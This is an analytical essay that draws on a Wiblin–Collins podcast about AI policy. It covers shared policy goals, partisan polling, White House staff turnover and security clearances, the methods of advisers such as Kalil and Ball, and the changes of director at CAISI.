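Wiblin listed about ten groups with different fears about AI and asked which policies could appeal to several of them at once. Collins thought clearer standards and benchmarks were close to a "no-brainer". People who buy cars and medicines can rely on someone having tested them, and he wanted AI users to have a similar assurance, perhaps from something like the nutrition label on food. He also favoured much more public money for research, from alignment to everyday ethics, because companies have too little reason to pay for it.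 Both men favoured interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside a model, because it could reveal bias in a lending system as well as deception by a superintelligence. Wiblin suggested strict cybersecurity for frontier models, and Collins agreed.

Collins also brought up privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets people train a model without the model's owner seeing the data in readable form. In federated learning, for example, hospitals could each train a tumour detector on their own mammograms and share only the resulting changes to the model. Related methods might let an inspector verify the size of a company's training run without seeing anything else. These methods have historically needed a lot of extra computing power.

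Wiblin then suggested making skilled immigration easier, and Collins agreed. Collins thought both parties wanted more skilled immigration, but that each withheld its support to get concessions on other migrants. He admitted that someone afraid of rapid AI progress might object to bringing in the people who would speed it up.

A survey of state legislators supports part of this list. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Republicans and Democrats gave similar support to research funding and to making companies assess the risks of certain products. But Republicans were much less supportive of encouraging skilled immigration, which counts against Collins's belief in a consensus. They were also 31 percentage points less supportive of building the government's own AI expertise. Only about 2% of the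 legislators invited took part, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The same researchers studied a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which several legislators disputed. To get the bill passed, the supporters talked about transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The bill then passed unanimously. The new framing won votes but also changed what the law required, a drawback that Collins's advice on presentation doesn't mention.

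### Existential risk, ethics and openness

Wiblin couldn't see why people who worry about extinction and people who work on present harms, such as discrimination by software, should be at odds, since neither group resents cancer researchers. Collins thought each group believed it was competing with the other for limited money and attention. He also blamed "totalising" reasoning by some people worried about extinction, who multiply a small reduction in extinction risk by an enormous number of lives and conclude that nothing else matters. He called himself a pluralist and urged the podcast's listeners to take the people working on present harms more seriously. He proposed increasing the total funding and letting a citizens' assembly, or another process that people accept as fair, divide it.

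More money wouldn't settle the conflict between security and openness. If the government confines the most capable models to a few well-guarded companies, they will be harder for thieves and terrorists to get, but also for small firms and university researchers, and those few companies will gain a lot of power. Collins experienced this difference when he moved from DeepMind, where people wanted to publish their best work, to government, where the best work was secret.

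Wiblin thought that how to balance security against openness and speed depended mainly on how likely extinction is. He reckoned that a one-in-two chance means 4 billion expected deaths, which makes worries about competition law look minor, whereas at one in 10,000 it would make sense to favour openness and speed. But with 8 billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance still means 800,000 expected deaths, so there is a serious case for some security even then.

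Collins compared the problem to gun control, where almost nobody wants to let people own hydrogen bombs or to ban kitchen knives, and people argue about the weapons in between. But researchers have plenty of data on gun deaths and none on human extinction. Wiblin mentioned a project that brought together AI experts and people with good forecasting records, whose estimates of extinction risk did not converge even after long discussion. Collins hoped that agreed safety benchmarks would give such people something to measure. He also warned that many generations have believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and that the world would be worse if each had been free to set other values aside.

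### Whether the parties would divide

A listener asked whether AI would become a partisan issue in the US. Collins wanted to say no, but he had watched vaccines become one. His one reason for hope, which he called somewhat depressing, was that both parties agreed on competing with China.

By 2026 politicians had partly divided along party lines over AI regulation. In the state survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation of AI. Jacobson and colleagues found that cooperation became harder as legislators moved from disclosure rules to stronger measures. In Washington, the Trump administration favours voluntary agreements, but not all Republicans follow it. Senator Rounds, for example, joined a Democrat to call for federal safety standards.

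The public is much less divided. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (Labow, 2026), 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slow, and people in both parties were concerned (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Few thought either party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. He has resisted calls to slow down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

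Collins's hedged forecast has held up fairly well, but the poll doesn't support his reason for it. Slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important for the government. About eight in ten said the same of protecting workers and of keeping AI under human control. Some of them may have been thinking of autonomous weapons or automated benefits decisions rather than a rogue superintelligence. Even so, "human control" is a plain way to describe what alignment researchers want, and an elected official in 2026 has a domestic reason to listen to concerns described that way.

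## What makes staff effective in government

An expert who can explain a risk well still has to find the official who can act on it, and Collins found it surprisingly hard to learn who that was. At DeepMind, he could teach himself how the company worked from documents, videos and code notebooks. At the White House, most of that knowledge was in people's heads. He said staff shared a remarkable amount of it over one-on-one coffees, and newcomers often needed the right introduction to arrange one.

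Organisation charts didn't help much, because some groups with dull names were very powerful and some that sounded important weren't. Even to learn how to use the office printer, a new employee had to ask a colleague or find someone who still had a five-year-old PDF that was half out of date.

Collins attributed the lack of public explanations of how government works partly to habit, since government is an old institution where few people think of posting one online. He also blamed self-interest, because people who know how it works have an advantage over those who don't. Wiblin suggested that officials also keep quiet to protect themselves from journalists and the groups they regulate, but Collins thought that explained only a small part of it.

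Wiblin's explanation may deserve more weight than that. Dean Ball, who advised on AI at OSTP in 2025, wrote about his first day in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. New staff learn that the Freedom of Information Act covers everything they write on official devices, because OSTP legally counts as an agency. The president's opponents can request unclassified messages and publish them with little context. An OSTP employee therefore has good reason not to write down which agency is being obstructive, even if she would happily tell a colleague.

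Collins wanted people to write guides for newcomers from the technology industry, like the blog posts that had taught him machine learning. A few now exist. The newsletter Statecraft interviews officials, often as they leave, about how they got things done, and Horizon runs a website of guides to federal agencies. Horizon says some of its guides are a little out of date. Its June 2026 guide described Susie Wiles as a central figure in the response to AI, and she has since left her post. Advice on how to run a meeting stays useful for longer than a list of who is powerful, so newcomers will probably still need to meet people for coffee to learn who has influence.

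### Turnover

Guides go out of date partly because people leave quickly. Collins said White House posts typically last 12 to 24 months, while some career officials join a department straight from university and stay until they retire. Many White House staff are on loan from a department and go back after a fixed term. When he left OSTP after a year, a significant share of the people he had met on arrival had gone.

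If every post lasted 18 months and start dates were evenly spread, two thirds of a new adviser's colleagues would be gone within a year of her arrival. Each colleague would be equally likely to have any amount of time left, from nothing to 18 months, so 12/18 of them would have less than a year left. The share would be half if posts lasted 24 months, and all of them would be gone if posts lasted 12.

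Actual turnover seems to be lower. In *Presidential Capacity*, Lowande and Birdsong (2024) compared lists of White House staff from 1995 to 2024. Within a president's term, between 36% and 39% of staff were new each year, or 40.5% excluding support staff. On the same simple assumptions, 40.5% a year implies posts of about 30 months. But Collins may well be right about his own office, because the lists don't cover OSTP, and because they are compiled each July, they miss anyone who arrives in August and leaves the following June.

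Even the lower figure is about four times the rate in the rest of the executive branch and well above the 25% average in Congress. Nearly 89% of the staff are new in the year a president takes over, so an adviser who arrives that spring will lose few colleagues at first and many later.

Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) put turnover among the most senior White House staff at 37% by mid-June 2026, about 17 months into the term. Brookings counts promotions as turnover, so some of those people still work at the White House. The figure also leaves out most of the cuts to the NSC's staff, which a White House official described to NPR as a deliberate "right sizing" (*Less personnel drama but still sky high turnover*, 2026).

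High turnover makes unwritten knowledge a bigger problem, because each person who leaves takes some of it along. Turnover also strengthens career officials. Wiblin pointed out that someone who dislikes a project can wait a year for its sponsor to leave. Ball, who left after about four months, also saw a danger in staying too long. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he imagined himself two years on, ignoring a newcomer's great idea because he saw the newcomer as competition.

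### Security clearances

Collins thought few decisions depend on classified information. But the most senior officials all have security clearances and want to know as much as possible, so the meetings and papers closest to their decisions tend to include classified reporting whether or not anyone needs it. An adviser without a clearance misses those meetings.

Ball said officials also sometimes classify a discussion to keep people out of it. A top-secret meeting has to take place in a specially secured room, and he wasn't sure the National Science Foundation had one.

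People get a security clearance through a job that requires it. They can then move to similar jobs without repeating the whole process, which makes them attractive to employers. Applicants list their foreign travel and contacts on a form, and investigators check the answers and interview the applicants. Collins, who had spent much of his life abroad, found the form vague about how well you have to know someone before they count as a contact. He recommended paying a lawyer for an hour's advice, since listing too few people breaks the law and listing too many creates needless work.

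Collins never learned how the investigators reach their decisions, but he suspected that their incentives tempt them to reject too many people. An investigator who approves a single spy will look very bad, but one who turns away 50 people with deep knowledge of Chinese politics will never hear about it.

Collins said he was guessing from stories he had heard. His guess is plausible but very hard to check, because nobody finds out which rejected applicants would have been trustworthy. If he is right, AI policy suffers more than most fields, because many American AI researchers have worked with Chinese colleagues.

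Horizon warns that the full clearances required by the NSA and other intelligence agencies, which often involve a polygraph test, can take a year or more, or most of a typical White House posting. Some AI work at the Energy Department, CAISI and the Treasury is unclassified, so newcomers can start there sooner. But the cyberattack test under the June 2026 order is classified, so a clearance probably matters more in AI policy now than when Collins gave his advice.

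### Getting things done without formal power

Staff who have a clearance and know how the institution works still can't order an agency to do anything. Ball said OSTP controls no budget and none of the important choke points in policymaking. Like Collins, he had to learn how to be useful without formal power. He learned by questioning former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term. He had assumed he would need a promotion to "special assistant to the president", but they told him titles matter less than he expected, and he found that nobody cared about those below the very top rank. People invited him to meetings if they thought he would say something helpful.

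The fullest account of these methods comes from Tom Kalil, who spent 16 years in the White House under Clinton and Obama and was OSTP's deputy director for policy. Kalil (2017) turned his experience into a set of maxims in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*. He explained three of them in Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*.

One way for staff to be effective is to find out who "owns the paper". Government decisions take effect through documents, such as an executive order, a budget or a call for research proposals, so an adviser should work out which document has to change and who is drafting it. When people asked Kalil how he got a line into the State of the Union address, he said he had talked to the speechwriter. The answer disappointed them, but the hard part had been getting to know the speechwriter.

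Kalil also learned to follow up. The White House would hold a meeting and assume the agency was making progress, when the person responsible had hit an obstacle and told nobody. If the agency heard from the White House only once, it might conclude that the matter wasn't a priority. Kalil ended meetings by agreeing on the next step, and later checked whether it had happened.

His third maxim is to make it easy for people to agree. If an agency had no expert to run a project, he asked whether it could hire one. If it couldn't, he asked whether it would find a desk and a phone for someone it wouldn't have to pay. When he wanted the head of OSTP to write to a cabinet secretary, he drafted the email himself.

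Ball used much the same methods to write Trump's AI Action Plan, a 2025 strategy with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. He had a draft close to the final version by late April and spent the next two and a half months winning over the agencies. Ball "held the pen", so when two agencies wanted incompatible changes, he decided between them. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, which reduced objections and the risk of a leak, and he used AI to predict their objections. He also visited agencies in person after getting the kind of private tip Collins described. It came from an earlier Statecraft guest, whom Ball declined to name because the conversation had been private.

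Both men also settled the main points before a meeting began. Ball's first meeting with the agencies was a disaster, and he came to think that a good meeting should confirm what the important participants had already accepted. Kalil asked his staff whether they had "pre-sold" their position, according to a summary of his essay by the fundraising consultancy Helen Brown Group. Both also used deadlines, and Ball's favourite was a presidential event, because nobody wants to be unprepared when the president is about to speak.

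Collins, Kalil and Ball served presidents of both parties, so their agreement is some evidence that relationships matter more than formal authority, but it is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. All three worked at OSTP, which has always had to rely on persuasion, and an official at the Treasury or the budget office might describe government differently. Kalil's ideas also circulate among former OSTP staff, and he suggested the idea for Statecraft, so Ball may have been repeating those ideas as much as confirming them. None of the three describes people who did all this and still failed.

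Collins and Ball disagree about how much staff fight over turf. Collins found the White House less cut-throat than he had feared, but still thought people used information as power. Ball said he had seen more infighting at think tanks and universities. He credited OSTP's small staff, perhaps 25 or 30 people compared with about 150 under Biden, because two large teams with overlapping subjects will argue about the boundary. He also allowed that the administration was still young. Yet he complained that career officials left out context when they sent him recommendations to approve within two hours, which sounds a lot like the behavior Collins described.

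A small staff makes it harder to follow Kalil's maxim about following up, because somebody has to keep checking on the agencies after the announcement. Ball agreed that carrying out the Action Plan would be harder than writing it, and said OSTP would need more people. The NSC's decline had also left OSTP stronger within the White House but weaker in dealing with the departments, because it no longer had the NSC's backing.

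### Who suits the work

Wiblin mentioned that the journalist Ezra Klein was dismayed by how many people worried about AI safety had joined AI companies rather than government. Wiblin wondered whether some of them had chosen sensibly, since people who do well in a lab might fail badly in Washington.

Collins agreed that technical work and government work need different temperaments. Someone who loves theoretical discussions in computer science and hates "wrangling people in bureaucracies" would probably be miserable in a job that consists of large meetings and trying to reach consensus. He advised anyone considering a move into government to ask people in similar jobs how they spend their days. Still, he thought too many technical people had ruled themselves out of government work.

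Ball said that on the first morning, a new White House adviser might have two hours to approve a diplomat's speech in Indonesia, a question about how another department should spend $27 million, and 27 meeting requests from lobbyists and interest groups. The adviser might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about such requests that day, but five at most by the end of the first month. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, and that staff should arrive with their ideas already worked out.

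On the other hand, Ball was getting the hang of running meetings by his second or third, which supports Collins's view that people can learn more of this than they expect. His case is only partial evidence, because he had spent ten years at policy think tanks and was never a laboratory researcher. He also left partly because the next stage needed people who knew the agencies, and he thought others would do it better.

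### Routes in and out

Collins advised technical people to start with someone of a similar background who already does the work they want, or with an organisation that helps people make the move. He named the Horizon Fellowship, the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and CSET, the think tank where he had been a fellow. Horizon pays and trains its fellows and matches them with an office. These programmes are a larger version of Kalil's offer of a free expert. Kalil now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, whose *Policy Entrepreneurship* explains that outside organisations pay the stipends of congressional fellows, who work as temporary congressional employees.

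Demand for AI staff has grown since the Mythos crisis. In June 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place people in federal offices faster. The government's Tech Force programme, which brings in technologists for limited periods, was recruiting about 1,000 people, and Trump had ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on. Horizon says some agencies with important AI duties have only a handful of AI staff, if any. Horizon recruits for these jobs, so it has an interest in saying this, but the shortage looks real. CISA, for instance, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year just as Trump gave it more to do.

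Ball took a different route into government. He left his think tank job to write about AI full time and launched his newsletter in January 2024, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He was working in the White House little more than a year later.

Collins also encouraged policy experts to join AI companies, though he thought the companies needed them less because most already had good policy teams. He warned them that policy would no longer be everyone's main concern. He also advised them to decide honestly how much machine learning they want to learn. Reading the abstracts from a research conference and judging which results matter takes far more work than explaining ChatGPT at the level of a magazine article. Some people do well in policy jobs at AI companies without that knowledge, but Collins remembered feeling alienated at DeepMind lunches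 where he had no idea what anyone was talking about.

### The Burns appointment

Collins told Wiblin that people with technical knowledge of AI could contribute a great deal in government because so few of them worked there. The Commerce Department seemed to share this view in April 2026, when it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

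Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Commerce selected Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Ian Duncan of the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the Post's explanation that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

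The two accounts are fairly consistent on timing, since someone four days into a job is usually still onboarding. They differ on who made the decision, and only the Post gives a reason. That reason is believable because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. It would also be reasonable to worry about a recent Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's models, but Commerce could have seen this before it chose him.

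If the Post is right, Collins's advice needs a caveat, because the job that makes an expert valuable can also tie him to a company the administration is fighting with. Much of the best knowledge of frontier models is inside a few companies. Political appointees also have to show loyalty. Ball said White House interviewers, as in every administration, checked whether candidates would be faithful agents of the president, partly by asking them to predict his view on questions they had never discussed with him. The officials who choose appointees could have the same lopsided incentives that Collins suspected among clearance screeners, since they are easier to blame for appointing someone disloyal than for turning away an expert.

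Fall also left quickly, resigning on 20 July after about three months. Quartz (2026) reported that Commerce gave no reason but promised to name a new director in the coming weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took on the job in the meantime as well as his own. Raman, a former engineering dean, had been sworn in at NIST only three weeks earlier.
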